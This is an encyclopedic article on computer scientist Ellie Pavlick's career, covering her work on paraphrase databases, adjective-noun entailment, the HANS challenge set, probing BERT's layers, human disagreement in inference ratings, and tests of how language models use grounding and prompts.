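# Ellie Pavlick: career and research from Penn to Brown University and Google DeepMind

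## Education and doctoral research on human judgments of meaning

Ellie Pavlick is a computer scientist who studies how people and language models represent meaning. According to her Brown CS faculty page, as of December 2026 she is the Briger Family Distinguished Associate Professor of Computer Science at Brown University, with an appointment in linguistics, and an associate chair of her department. She leads Brown's Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab and is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. She is also the first director of the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), which is based at Brown and funded by the US National Science Foundation.

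Her field is natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that gets computers to work with human language. It includes spam filters, machine translation and language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict words in text. Pavlick's doctoral work came before large language models (LLMs) and centers on an older problem, natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. For example, anyone who accepts "I just got a new puppy" will also accept "I just got a new dog," so the first sentence *entails* the second. The reverse fails, since the dog may be ten years old. The example is Pavlick's own, from Penn Current's *Student Spotlight with Ellie Pavlick* (2016), where she said that to a computer, "dog" and "puppy" are simply two different stored values,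 no more alike than 4 and 27.

In logic, entailment must hold without exception, but NLP researchers use a looser definition, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical person who read the premise would probably infer the hypothesis. In one dataset of the period, a sentence about two dogs running along a beach entails "Two dogs are playing on the beach." Pavlick and her doctoral adviser, Chris Callison-Burch, point out in *Most "babies" are "little" and most "problems" are "huge"* (2016) that the dogs could be running from a bear. Under the looser definition, the right answer is whatever people would conclude, so researchers have to ask people, preferably many of them.

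### From economics and saxophone to Penn

In 2012, Pavlick earned a BA in economics from Johns Hopkins University and a bachelor's in saxophone performance from the Peabody Conservatory. She came to computing through a research job with a microeconomics professor who needed plots made in MATLAB, a programming environment for numerical work. She had never programmed, and she recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (2025) that she did not even know what question to ask. So she took an introductory class, enjoyed it, and started working with the one professor who "was doing language stuff."

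When one of her professors left for the University of Pennsylvania, Pavlick followed and pursued a PhD instead of the master's degree she had planned, according to Brown CS's (2017) announcement of her hiring. The professor may have been Callison-Burch, a specialist in paraphrasing and machine translation who, according to his University of Pennsylvania CV, left Johns Hopkins in August 2013 and started at Penn that September. In her dissertation, Pavlick thanked Callison-Burch for believing in her "well before I had any idea what I was doing." She has never quite lost the feeling of being a newcomer, and Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* (2024) still presents her as an outsider in computer science.

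At Penn the two taught a course called "Crowdsourcing and Human Computation." Crowdsourcing means collecting judgments or data from many online workers, usually for a small payment per task. NLP researchers mostly used Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers are anonymous, so a researcher who needs Tamil speakers, for example, can't easily tell who speaks the language. In *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014), Pavlick and colleagues offered paid translation tasks in 100 languages, which let them check workers' claims about the languages they spoke against the quality of their translations.

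Students in the course also helped build the Gun Violence Database from local news reports of shootings. Pavlick and colleagues presented it to NLP researchers in 2016. Software could not yet extract facts from such articles reliably, but Pavlick thought social scientists could use paid readers until it could. Callison-Burch told The Brown Daily Herald (2018) that they had hoped to monitor gun violence across the United States this way, but that the project was cut short.

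Pavlick was one of a dozen Facebook Fellows for 2016–17, an award that supports doctoral research, and she spent the summer of 2016 as an intern at Google. Her research summary in Facebook Research's *Ellie Pavlick* illustrates the problem she was working on, which was how a machine could learn when one word can replace another without changing the meaning. For example, "leader" can replace "head" in "the head of the company" but not in "the head of the femur."

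### The Paraphrase Database

Callison-Burch's group already had a very large list of candidate swaps. The Paraphrase Database (PPDB), which he, Juri Ganitkevitch and Benjamin Van Durme released in 2013, rests on a trick with translations. Take a large body of text in English and German and let software line up the words and phrases that translate each other. In one sentence "put in prison" lines up with *festgenommen*; in another, "incarcerated" does. The two English phrases share a translation, so they go on the list as possible paraphrases. A simple formula gives each pair a score:

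p(e₂ | e₁) ≈ Σ_f p(e₂ | f) · p(f | e₁)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the English phrases and f is any foreign phrase that links them. The formula multiplies the probability that e₁ translates into f by the probability that f translates back into e₂, then adds up these products for all f.

This method doesn't require a definition of "meaning the same thing," which is also its weakness. Software misaligns words, and foreign words can have several senses. The first version ranked "embayments" as the best paraphrase for "berries" and "racks" as the third best, presumably because the French *baies* can mean all three.

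Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues addressed this in *PPDB 2.0* (2015) by having five people rate each of 26,455 phrase pairs on a five-point scale. They averaged the ratings and fitted a regression to predict them from 209 features of a pair, such as how many letters or words the phrases share and how similar their typical contexts are. They then used the regression to re-rank the whole database. On phrases held out from the fitting, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match). Similarity between word vectors, the popular alternative at the time, reached 0.46. After the re-ranking, the top paraphrases for "berries" were strawberries, raspberries, blueberries and blackberries.

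PPDB 2.0 contains more than 100 million paraphrases, but most are poor. When Pavlick and colleagues had people rate every candidate paraphrase for 100 phrases drawn from Wikipedia, only 16% averaged 3 or better out of 5, and 1% reached 4.5. The ranking of the paraphrases therefore mattered more than the size of the database.

The other addition was a label for the relation between the two phrases. "Strawberries" is more specific than "berries" and "fruit" is more general, so a system that treats all three as synonyms will draw false conclusions. For *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*, also from 2015, Pavlick, Bos and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers choose how phrase X related to phrase Y: the same, more specific, more general, the opposite, mutually exclusive, related in some other way, or unrelated. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority answer became its label.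 They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). A classifier trained on their answers matched the majority label for 79% of new pairs, and the team used it to label the rest. In the smallest and cleanest edition of PPDB, most pairs were labeled equivalent, while in the largest the most common label was no entailment relation.

The team tested whether the labels helped a machine to reason by giving them to Nutcracker, an NLI system that translates sentences into logic and searches for a proof. With WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, Nutcracker found proofs for 1,051 sentence pairs. Adding the PPDB labels raised that to 1,230, or 17% more. Accuracy rose only from 77.5% to 78.4%, because the system answers "neutral" whenever it finds no proof, and that answer is often right. Labels taken directly from human workers would have raised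 accuracy only to 78.6%, so the classifier was not the limiting factor.

### The dissertation and the adjective experiment

PPDB treats each phrase as a single unit. That cannot work for language in general, because people keep producing new phrases, and a reader has to build their meaning from the parts. Pavlick's dissertation, *Compositional Lexical Semantics in Natural Language Inference* (2017), is mainly about how the parts combine. In it, she complained that the models of the time could detect that two expressions were "similar" but not in what way, and she turned to linguistics for help. Her committee included Ido Dagan, whose definition of the NLI task she used, and the linguist Florian Schwarz, whose teaching she credited as the largest single influence on her approach to research.

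She studied about the smallest case of composition, one adjective and one noun. Semantics textbooks sort adjectives by how they change the set of things a noun refers to. A red car is a car, a fake gun is not a gun, and an alleged thief may or may not be a thief. Most adjectives are supposed to narrow the set, as "red" does, so builders of NLI systems had adopted the convenient rule that adding an adjective adds information. Under this rule, "She is wearing a dress" does not entail "She is wearing a red dress."

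Pavlick and Callison-Burch tested the rule against human readers' judgments. They distinguished five relations between a noun and the same noun with an adjective, and adding the adjective to a sentence or removing it produces a different pattern for each relation.

| Relation | Adding the adjective | Removing the adjective | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction (the textbook rule) | Unknown | Follows | brown dog |
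| Equivalence | Follows | Follows | entire universe |
| Reverse entailment | Follows | Unknown | possible solution |
| Exclusion | Contradicts | Contradicts | former senator |
| Independence | Unknown | Unknown | alleged criminal |

They took sentences from news, image captions, online debates and fiction in which the writer had used a noun without an adjective, and inserted one that often goes with it. Mechanical Turk workers were asked to assume that the original sentence was true and rate how likely the new one was to be true as well, from 1 (definite contradiction) to 5 (definite entailment). Three workers rated each pair. The researchers discarded pairs that any worker found senseless or on which no two workers gave the same score, which left 5,560.

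Using bare-noun sentences made their thesis harder to support. In a pilot with sentences that originally contained the adjective, workers much more often judged that it was already implied. For example, if a sentence mentions investor confidence, readers can tell that "the system" is the financial system.

The textbook rule held up well in image captions, where the vast majority of adjectives narrowed the noun, but it often failed elsewhere. In the online debates, 36% of the adjective-noun combinations were equivalent to the plain noun. Some adjectives describe the typical case, as in "sandy beach." Others state an importance that readers take for granted. The paper's title comes from this second group, since people assume that a problem worth mentioning is huge. The same adjective can also be implied by one noun and contradicted by another. If someone has a baby, it is safe to say they have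 a little baby, but someone who has control does not have little control.

About 5% of the pairs fitted none of the five relations. For example, when told that President Bush was going to Michigan to talk about the economy, workers judged it false that he would talk about the Japanese economy. But when told that he would talk about the Japanese economy, they agreed that he would talk about the economy. The first judgment is a sensible guess about what a president would discuss, but the two judgments are inconsistent in terms of sets. The dissertation adds a test of 60 adjectives of the "fake" and "alleged" kinds. Workers treated the "alleged" kind much like ordinary narrowing adjectives, while the "fake" kind could produce any of the five relations, depending on the sentence.

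Pavlick and Callison-Burch then tested the NLI systems of the time on a yes-or-no version of the task, which asked whether the sentence with the added adjective follows. The answer was usually no in the test set of 387 pairs, so a system that always answered "no" would have scored 85%. The best system tested, a recurrent neural network, scored 87%, or about eight more correct answers. People scored 93%. The systems had only about 5,000 examples to learn from, but even a network first trained on 500,000 general sentence pairs did not come close to human performance.

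A simple rule that gives each adjective its most frequent answer from the training data scored 92%, almost as well as people. The paper treats this as further evidence of the systems' weakness, since they had failed to learn even that much. That is fair, but the result also means that context decided few of the test items, which is awkward for the paper's argument that context makes it impossible to look these inferences up in a dictionary. The filtering probably contributed, because it removed from the test set the pairs with middling scores, where context might have mattered most. *Testing large language models on compositionality and inference with phrase-level adjective-noun entailment* (Bertolini, Weeds and Weir, 2022) later introduced a new benchmark to test language models on the same question.

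### What the crowd's answers can settle

These results show that the textbook classes are not a sound way to predict what readers will conclude, which is how engineers had been using them. A semanticist could still accept every result and keep the classes. The people who rated the Bush sentences knew that the Japanese economy is an economy, but they were reasoning about what an American president is likely to discuss in Michigan. Linguists have long separated that kind of reasoning, called pragmatics, from what words denote. Pavlick and Callison-Burch had already conceded this, noting that they had asked whether a statement about one thing was also true of another, not whether the one thing is a kind of the other.

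The ratings are also averages. These are stable: when new workers re-rated a tenth of the pairs, their scores correlated well with the first round (0.77). But a score of 3 can come from three people who were unsure, or from two who answered 4 and one who answered 1, so the average doesn't distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. Pavlick later studied such disagreement in its own right.

A rating also doesn't show what the adjective contributed. Workers can confirm that a roaring crowd is an enthusiastic crowd without explaining what "enthusiastic" means. In the last part of her dissertation, Pavlick used web text instead of ratings to study what modifiers contribute. Few people write "Charles Mingus was a 1950s American jazz composer," but many sentences describe him as a composer, place him in the 1950s or connect him with America. Her method finds a plain-language paraphrase for each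 modifier ("1950s composers" becomes "composers active in the 1950s") and then looks for people who satisfy all of them. On classes taken from the titles of Wikipedia's category pages, it outperformed methods that treat the class name as a single unit. It depends on writers having stated somewhere how the modifier relates to the noun, and Pavlick listed phrases for which that assumption fails.

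## Google and the tests of early language models

Pavlick's doctoral work on modifiers overlapped with her first job at Google. Penn Current reported in March 2016 that she would spend her summer internship there working on noun compounds, phrases such as "jazz composer" in which one noun modifies another. She and Marius Paşca, a Google researcher, studied phrases like "1950s American jazz composers," work that probably grew out of the internship.

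After her PhD, Pavlick spent a year at Google Research in New York before joining Brown in July 2018, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *New CS professor Pavlick seeks to unite tech, language*. She told the paper that an academic just has to finish ambitious research "before I die," while at Google such research means a three-year plan.

She kept a post at Google after the move. A 2019 paper lists her under both Google Research and Brown, and biographies from those years call her a research scientist at Google AI. By April 2024, Quanta Magazine listed her at Google DeepMind. Google had formed that unit a year earlier by merging DeepMind with part of Google Research, so she may not have changed jobs. The post appears to be current, since Brown Alumni Magazine mentioned it in December 2025 and a Colby College web page dated May 2026 also mentions it. However, the Colby text closely follows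 Pavlick's own web page, which still calls her an assistant professor and so may be out of date. Her page doesn't say when she started at DeepMind, which team she is on, or how she divides her time between Google and Brown.

### The 2018 workshop

Much of Pavlick's best-known work from this period came out of a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins in 2018. Researchers already had useful word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words, and the workshop team wanted the same for whole sentences. Sam Bowman had proposed the project, and she seems to have led it with him. One of the team's main papers lists the two of them last among its 16 authors, where senior researchers usually appear.

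Pavlick told Chris Potts and Sterling Alic in *Podcast episode* (2022) that new models kept making the workshop's plan out of date. ELMo, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, came out between the planning and the summer workshop. Google's BERT, which learns mainly by guessing words hidden in a text, came out as the workshop was ending. The team ended up comparing 19 tasks for training such models. In *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2019), Wang, Hula and colleagues found that predicting words was generally the best training task, but also that random baselines did worryingly well.

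Pavlick worked on evaluation with Ian Tenney of Google. They wanted to know what the models had learned about language, which a single benchmark score doesn't show. One way to find out is to test a model on sentences it will get wrong if it relies on shortcuts. Another is to examine its internal workings.

### HANS: three shortcuts

BERT scored 84% on MNLI, a standard NLI dataset with almost 400,000 training examples. But a model can label many such examples correctly without understanding them. Suppose the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge." The hypothesis follows, and a model could predict this just by checking that all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise. The same model would wrongly accept the hypothesis when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge."

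McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that BERT and three older models used this shortcut and two narrower ones. They built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), whose examples distinguish models that use the shortcuts from those that don't. The table gives BERT's accuracy on HANS, and guessing would score 50%.

| Shortcut: accept the hypothesis if it is... | Example where this fails | BERT where the shortcut works | BERT where it fails |
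|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor," so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken string of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced," so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran," so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The researchers generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS from templates. A shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. To rule out simpler explanations, the researchers used only plausible sentences and verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. BERT still scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor." The older models mostly did worse than BERT.

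The test is hard for people too. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

The training data seems to explain much of the failure. In MNLI, the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer in 2,158 examples and the wrong one in only 261. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise alone, so a model can get these right by learning another shortcut. BERT probably had the grammar it needed, because it did well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling subjects from objects. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, is unlikely to have erased this knowledge. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings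 During Fine-tuning?* (2020), which Pavlick and Tenney wrote with Merchant and Rahimtoroghi, found that fine-tuning mainly changes BERT's top layers.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, and BERT scored about 100% on every part of HANS. BERT might have memorized the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some sentence types left out of the training data. On sentences like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor," which does not entail "The senator saw the actor," accuracy rose from 1% to 93% without any training on that type. But when the only passives in the added examples were ones where the hypothesis doesn't follow, BERT apparently replaced one shortcut with another. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on passives where the hypothesis does follow, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists," which entails "The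 tourists supported the authors."

Pavlick used HANS again, with Zhang, to test a newer model, Llama 2, in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025). They expected training on machine-written examples to strengthen the shortcuts. It didn't, but it didn't necessarily weaken them either. The problem therefore persisted after BERT, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. HANS was also designed for models that researchers had trained on a particular NLI dataset, and most people now just give a model instructions.

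### Where BERT keeps its grammar

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labeled each word as a noun, verb and so on, the next worked out the sentence's grammar, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. BERT instead passes a sentence through a stack of identically structured layers, 24 in the large version, none of them assigned one of these tasks. Each layer turns the vectors for the words into new ones.

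In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Pavlick looked for the stages of that pipeline in BERT's layers. Tenney and Das were both at Google. The three used probing, which means training a small classifier to identify some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. They kept BERT fixed so that it could not adapt to the test. They gave the classifier only the vectors for the words in question, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

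For each of eight tasks, the classifier received a weighted mix of all the layers and learned which weights worked best. The researchers summarized these weights as a "center of gravity":

center of gravity = Σ_ℓ ℓ · s(ℓ)

Here ℓ is a layer's number and s(ℓ) is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. For example, if half the weight is on layer 4 and half on layer 8, the center of gravity is 6.

They also trained a series of classifiers, the first with access only to the input vectors and each later one with access to one more layer. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ, then

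expected layer = Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ_ℓ Δ(ℓ)

This is roughly the average layer at which the classifier starts getting an example right, excluding those it gets right from the input alone.

The tasks followed the order of the old pipeline: parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across most of the network.

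Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs," the classifiers first labeled "toronto" as a place. By layer 2 or 3 of the smaller, 12-layer BERT, they had identified it as the thing being "smoked," and between layers 3 and 7 they changed the label to an organization, the sports team, according to Tenney and colleagues' conference poster. A fixed pipeline would have trouble with this because it can't revise an earlier decision.

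### What a probe can't tell

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it, as Tenney and colleagues acknowledged in the paper. Pavlick was franker in the podcast, where she described the study as exploratory and its takeaway as "it looks like what we want it to look like." She said researchers would like to claim that working out semantic roles *depends* on working out parts of speech, but the study could not establish that.

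In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested more directly whether BERT uses the information that probes find. They erased a property from one layer at a time and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. A probe could identify parts of speech at every layer with more than 80% accuracy, but when BERT could see all the words, erasing this information hurt its predictions most at layer 11, near the top. This fits poorly with a pipeline that handles parts of speech first. The results for names of people and places were closer to those of the original study. Pavlick's lab later took up causal interventions of this kind.

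De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) questioned the order itself. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, they probed Dutch and multilingual versions of BERT and found that even the information for a single task was spread over different parts of the network.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original result but thought it partly reflected the distance between the relevant words. For example, finding the grammatical link between two distant words takes more layers than linking neighbors. When they compared examples of similar length, BERT processed grammatical links before names, but the order reversed when the links were long and the names were short. By varying the lengths, they could put seven of the tasks in 196 different orders.

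The most direct challenge is Niu, Lu and Penn's *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). They ran statistical tests on the published results, which Tenney and colleagues had judged mostly by eye. The expected layer matched the pipeline order very closely (a correlation of 0.93), but the center of gravity matched it only weakly (0.32, which could easily be chance). They also objected to averaging layer numbers at all. If the information for a task is spread evenly over 24 layers, its average will be near layer 12, so the task looks "later" than one concentrated near the bottom even though no layer specializes in it. The three tasks most concerned with meaning were spread out like this, and for every task the largest single improvement came within the first four layers.

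Niu and colleagues called the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive," and suggested that BERT might hold all these kinds of information together throughout its layers. Their criticism doesn't affect the more modest finding that a model trained on plain text had learned much of the grammar that linguists describe. Pavlick told Potts and Alic that some people saw such results as a defeat for linguistics, but she found them "so validating."

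### Disagreements that don't go away

Both studies relied on examples with one correct answer, but HANS already included cases where the answer was unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" might contradict "The actor helped the judge" or merely leave it open. The researchers often couldn't decide between "contradiction" and "neutral", so they combined the two into a single answer. Pavlick had met a similar difficulty in her doctoral research, where averaged ratings could hide disagreement.

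Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski of Google Research studied this using 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets. They had 50 Mechanical Turk workers rate each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable workers and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement is just noise. If it is, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve around the right answer, and collecting more of them should make that answer clearer. They fitted two models to most of the ratings for each pair, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one consensus answer. But for 20% of pairs, a second curve carried more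 than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models differed, the one with extra curves usually predicted the held-back ratings better. In these cases, asking more people mostly adds ratings on both sides. For example, people disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

The researchers tested whether people disagreed because they had seen too little text and were imagining different situations. They had people judge inferences from single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs. People disagreed more when they had more context, with the average variance of the ratings rising from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Given only the words, people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some decided that it ruled picnicking out. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest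 that people share default meanings for isolated words, while a longer text gives them more to interpret.

Longer texts are also more tiring, which could make ratings more erratic. But tiredness should scatter the ratings rather than split them into distinct groups, and the researchers' measure of such splits also rose, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences. It was almost the same for paragraphs, at 0.22, so the evidence that paragraphs divide people more than sentences do is weaker.

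BERT gives a probability for each possible answer, but these probabilities did not capture the splits. On the 289 pairs where BERT's top answer matched both the original label and the new majority, a measure of the mismatch between its probabilities and people's answers came to 0.37, while chance alone would produce about 0.03. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore proposed testing whether models can predict the whole range of human answers.

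By 2022 Pavlick thought this was only a "less wrong" way to run the test, since a model could predict how people's answers split without capturing why they disagreed. She had come to doubt the task itself, because people are rarely asked whether one sentence entails another. She preferred to test whether people can accommodate a description, for example whether readers carry on or get confused when a story puts someone next to a barbecue and then mentions "that machine."

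Other researchers took up the finding. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) was an early follow-up, and *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the causes into ten categories. Some causes are in the sentences, such as uncertainty over whether "technological advances" must include advances in electronics. Others are vague instructions or differences in how workers approach the task, so not every lasting disagreement is about meaning. More recent work includes *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which argues that NLI systems should detect ambiguity, and *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026).

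## The LUNAR Lab at Brown: people, grants and experiments

Brown hired Pavlick in 2017, and she arrived in July 2018. Within weeks, her new LUNAR Lab had more students than new labs usually do, according to The Brown Daily Herald. She became the Manning Assistant Professor of Computer Science in 2020 and the Briger Family Distinguished Associate Professor on July 1, 2024. These two titles and their dates come from Brown CS's *Ellie Pavlick Receives A Distinguished Named Chair*, which also gives 2017 as the year she came to Brown, apparently a mix-up between her hiring and her arrival. In 2024 she also won Brown's Early Career Research Achievement Award in the physical sciences, according to Brown CS.

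She also holds appointments in linguistics and in cognitive and psychological sciences, according to Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign. These roughly follow the path she described in the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Community Spotlight* (2024), from computer science to linguistics, then to cognitive science and increasingly to neuroscience. By 2024 she was also associate chair of computer science. Russin, Pavlick and Frank's *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (2025) discloses that she is a paid consultant for Google, which may be how she combines her jobs at Brown and Google.

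In January 2020, Brown announced two grants for Pavlick and her collaborators. The larger, $6 million from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, was the biggest the department had ever received, according to Brown CS's *Ellie Pavlick's Work With Language Acquisition And Information Retrieval*. It funded work on searching specialized documents in several languages. The software would ask the user a few questions to identify the topic, then reorganize its whole representation of language around the answers. The second grant, from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on teaching words to a computer in virtual reality. People would talk to the computer as they talk to toddlers, for example about fetching a plate and a glass for lunch, and it would learn to connect the words with the objects and actions it observed.

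The lab's first graduate students included Aaron Traylor, Albert Webson and Roma Patel. Webson, a former doctoral advisee of Pavlick's according to Brown CS, recalled that he and Pavlick argued about every paragraph and figure in their papers. Later members and co-authors include Dylan Ebert, Charles Lovering, Jack Merullo, Michael Lepori and Tian Yun. Jake Russin, a postdoctoral researcher, holds a joint appointment in the labs of Pavlick and the cognitive scientist Michael Frank, according to ScienceBlog.

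Pavlick's collaborators on the 2020 grants included Carsten Eickhoff in information retrieval, Stefanie Tellex in robotics, Daniel Ritchie in computer graphics and Roman Feiman in developmental psychology. Eickhoff has since moved to the University of Tübingen but still publishes with her. She also works with Chen Sun, a computer vision researcher. At the Carney Institute, she works mainly with Frank and with Thomas Serre, who studies vision in brains and machines.

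### Directions and colors

The DARPA project was about grounding, the connection of words to something outside language, such as perception, action or concepts. Most language models of the time learned only from text, so critics argued that they couldn't learn what words mean. A model may learn from text that north and south are opposites, but that isn't enough to work out which way to go when someone says "go north."

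Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model that knows how words relate to each other needs only a few examples to connect them all to a world. They used GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, and four smaller GPT-2 models. The world had to be represented in text. For directions, the model saw a grid of 0s with a single 1 and had to say where the 1 was. For colors, it saw an RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, and had to name the color. Each prompt contained labeled examples followed by a new case. The researchers did not change the models' weights.

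A model could have memorized the answers, since tables of RGB codes are common on the web, so Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds. Suppose the prompt labels the right-hand edge of the grid "north" and the bottom edge "east," a quarter turn from an ordinary map. A model that relies on memory will call the left-hand edge "west," while one that uses the relation between the words will call it "south," because it is opposite "north." The researchers rotated the colors by treating each code as a point in three-dimensional space and turning all 367 points together, which changes the codes but keeps the distances between colors. In a third version, they assigned the names at random, which destroys the relations.

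The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on words that were missing from the examples. In the first color test, the examples were the six primary and secondary colors plus 57 shades from one region of the color space, such as the reds. The model then had to name colors from outside that region. In the second test, the examples came from all over the color space.

| What GPT-3 had to name | True world | Rotated | Random | Guessing |
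|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions such as "left" and "up" | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colors from a new region | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |
| Colors from anywhere | 42% | 41% | 14% | under 1% |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the unrotated one, so memorization can't explain its success. None of the smaller models scored above 16%. GPT-3's mistakes were often sensible, such as "wine" for dark red.

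But a simpler strategy would also work after rotation. The scoring accepted "blue" for "navy blue," and rotation keeps similar colors together, so a model could find the closest code in the prompt and copy its label. Copying doesn't fully explain the results, because GPT-3 still scored about 19% on colors when the researchers required the exact name. However, it also scored 8% on that measure in the random world, where guessing among 367 names would be right about 0.3% of the time. That is hard to explain if the random world removed every clue.

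GPT-3 also failed a simple test of composition, the subject of Pavlick's dissertation. When the examples covered only north, south, east and west, it named compound directions such as "northeast" correctly 12% of the time, no better than guessing. It could name them only if the examples included some compound directions.

The experiment is evidence that a model can learn from text how colors relate to each other. It doesn't show that the model connects "red" with red things, since GPT-3 accepted whatever code the prompt gave for it. Pavlick accepts this, and told Quanta Magazine that mapping a name onto a color is arbitrary and that the relationships are what matter. Someone who thinks grounding requires perception would disagree, whatever the results with rotated codes.

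Other work supports the claim about structure. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), which Pavlick co-authored with Abdou, Kulmizev and others, compared models' representations of color words with a color space built to match human perception. The two corresponded significantly, with a closer match for warm colors than for cool ones. The philosophical paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) discusses such results as a possible route to grounding and notes that language and vision models seem to develop more similar structures as they get larger.

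Patel and Pavlick named their study's restriction to text as a major limitation. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo and colleagues (2022) addressed this limitation by training a single linear map from a vision model's representations into a language model that had learned only from text. The language model could use the images even though they had not changed it.

Training on images doesn't solve the problem of composition, though. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2024), Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, including Pavlick, tested CLIP, a model trained on images and text together. CLIP could combine a color and a shape for a single object, such as "red cube." Its performance dropped sharply when it had to track which concept went with which object, such as when telling "cube behind sphere" from "sphere behind cube."

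### Instructions that make no sense

Patel and Pavlick used examples to show GPT-3 what to do. By 2021, many researchers assumed that written instructions helped models the way they help people. Webson and Pavlick tested this assumption with NLI in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021). They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting a premise and a hypothesis. Some gave a sensible instruction ("Are we justified in saying that...?"). Others asked for the wrong task ("Is this a sports news?"), inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes, or added no words.

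With a few training examples, every model tested, including GPT-3, learned just as fast from irrelevant remarks as from proper instructions. T0++, a model trained on many written instructions, did well even without examples. It scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the hypothesis was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so it would have scored 52.7% if it had been judging grammar.

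The answer words mattered much more. Webson and Pavlick made ALBERT, their smallest model, answer "no" when the hypothesis followed and "yes" when it didn't. After 32 examples, its median accuracy was 22 points lower than with the normal answers. Models also learned more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no," though the meaning is nearly the same.

The prompts still affected the models' performance. The models did far worse when the templates added no words, and T0++, when given no examples, did better on average with proper instructions than with any other kind. Webson and Pavlick acknowledged that accuracy can't measure understanding directly, because someone can understand an instruction and still disregard it. But they argued that a person would do worse with a senseless instruction than with a sensible one, so models that did equally well with both were probably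 not reading instructions as people do.

They had not tested any people. Webson, Pavlick and two colleagues did so in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023). People who got an irrelevant instruction reliably ignored it and did the underlying task well, just like the models. When the instruction was misleading, people followed it but the models did not. The team therefore withdrew the claim about irrelevant prompts and kept the one about misleading prompts. They also warned against idealizing human behavior, a lesson Pavlick may have already learned from her doctoral work with paid readers.

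A comparison by other researchers supports the warning. An earlier study found that people understood short puzzles better than language models did, but the people could reread the text before answering. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) repeated the test without allowing rereading, and human accuracy fell below GPT-4's.

The models in the 2021 study are long out of date, but newer models are still sensitive to wording. For *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025), Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller presented hard optimization problems either in textbook form or as everyday tasks. A graph-coloring problem, for example, might be presented as planning a party. The best models they tested solved the textbook versions more accurately. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better overall, but their performance still varied a lot between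 presentations.

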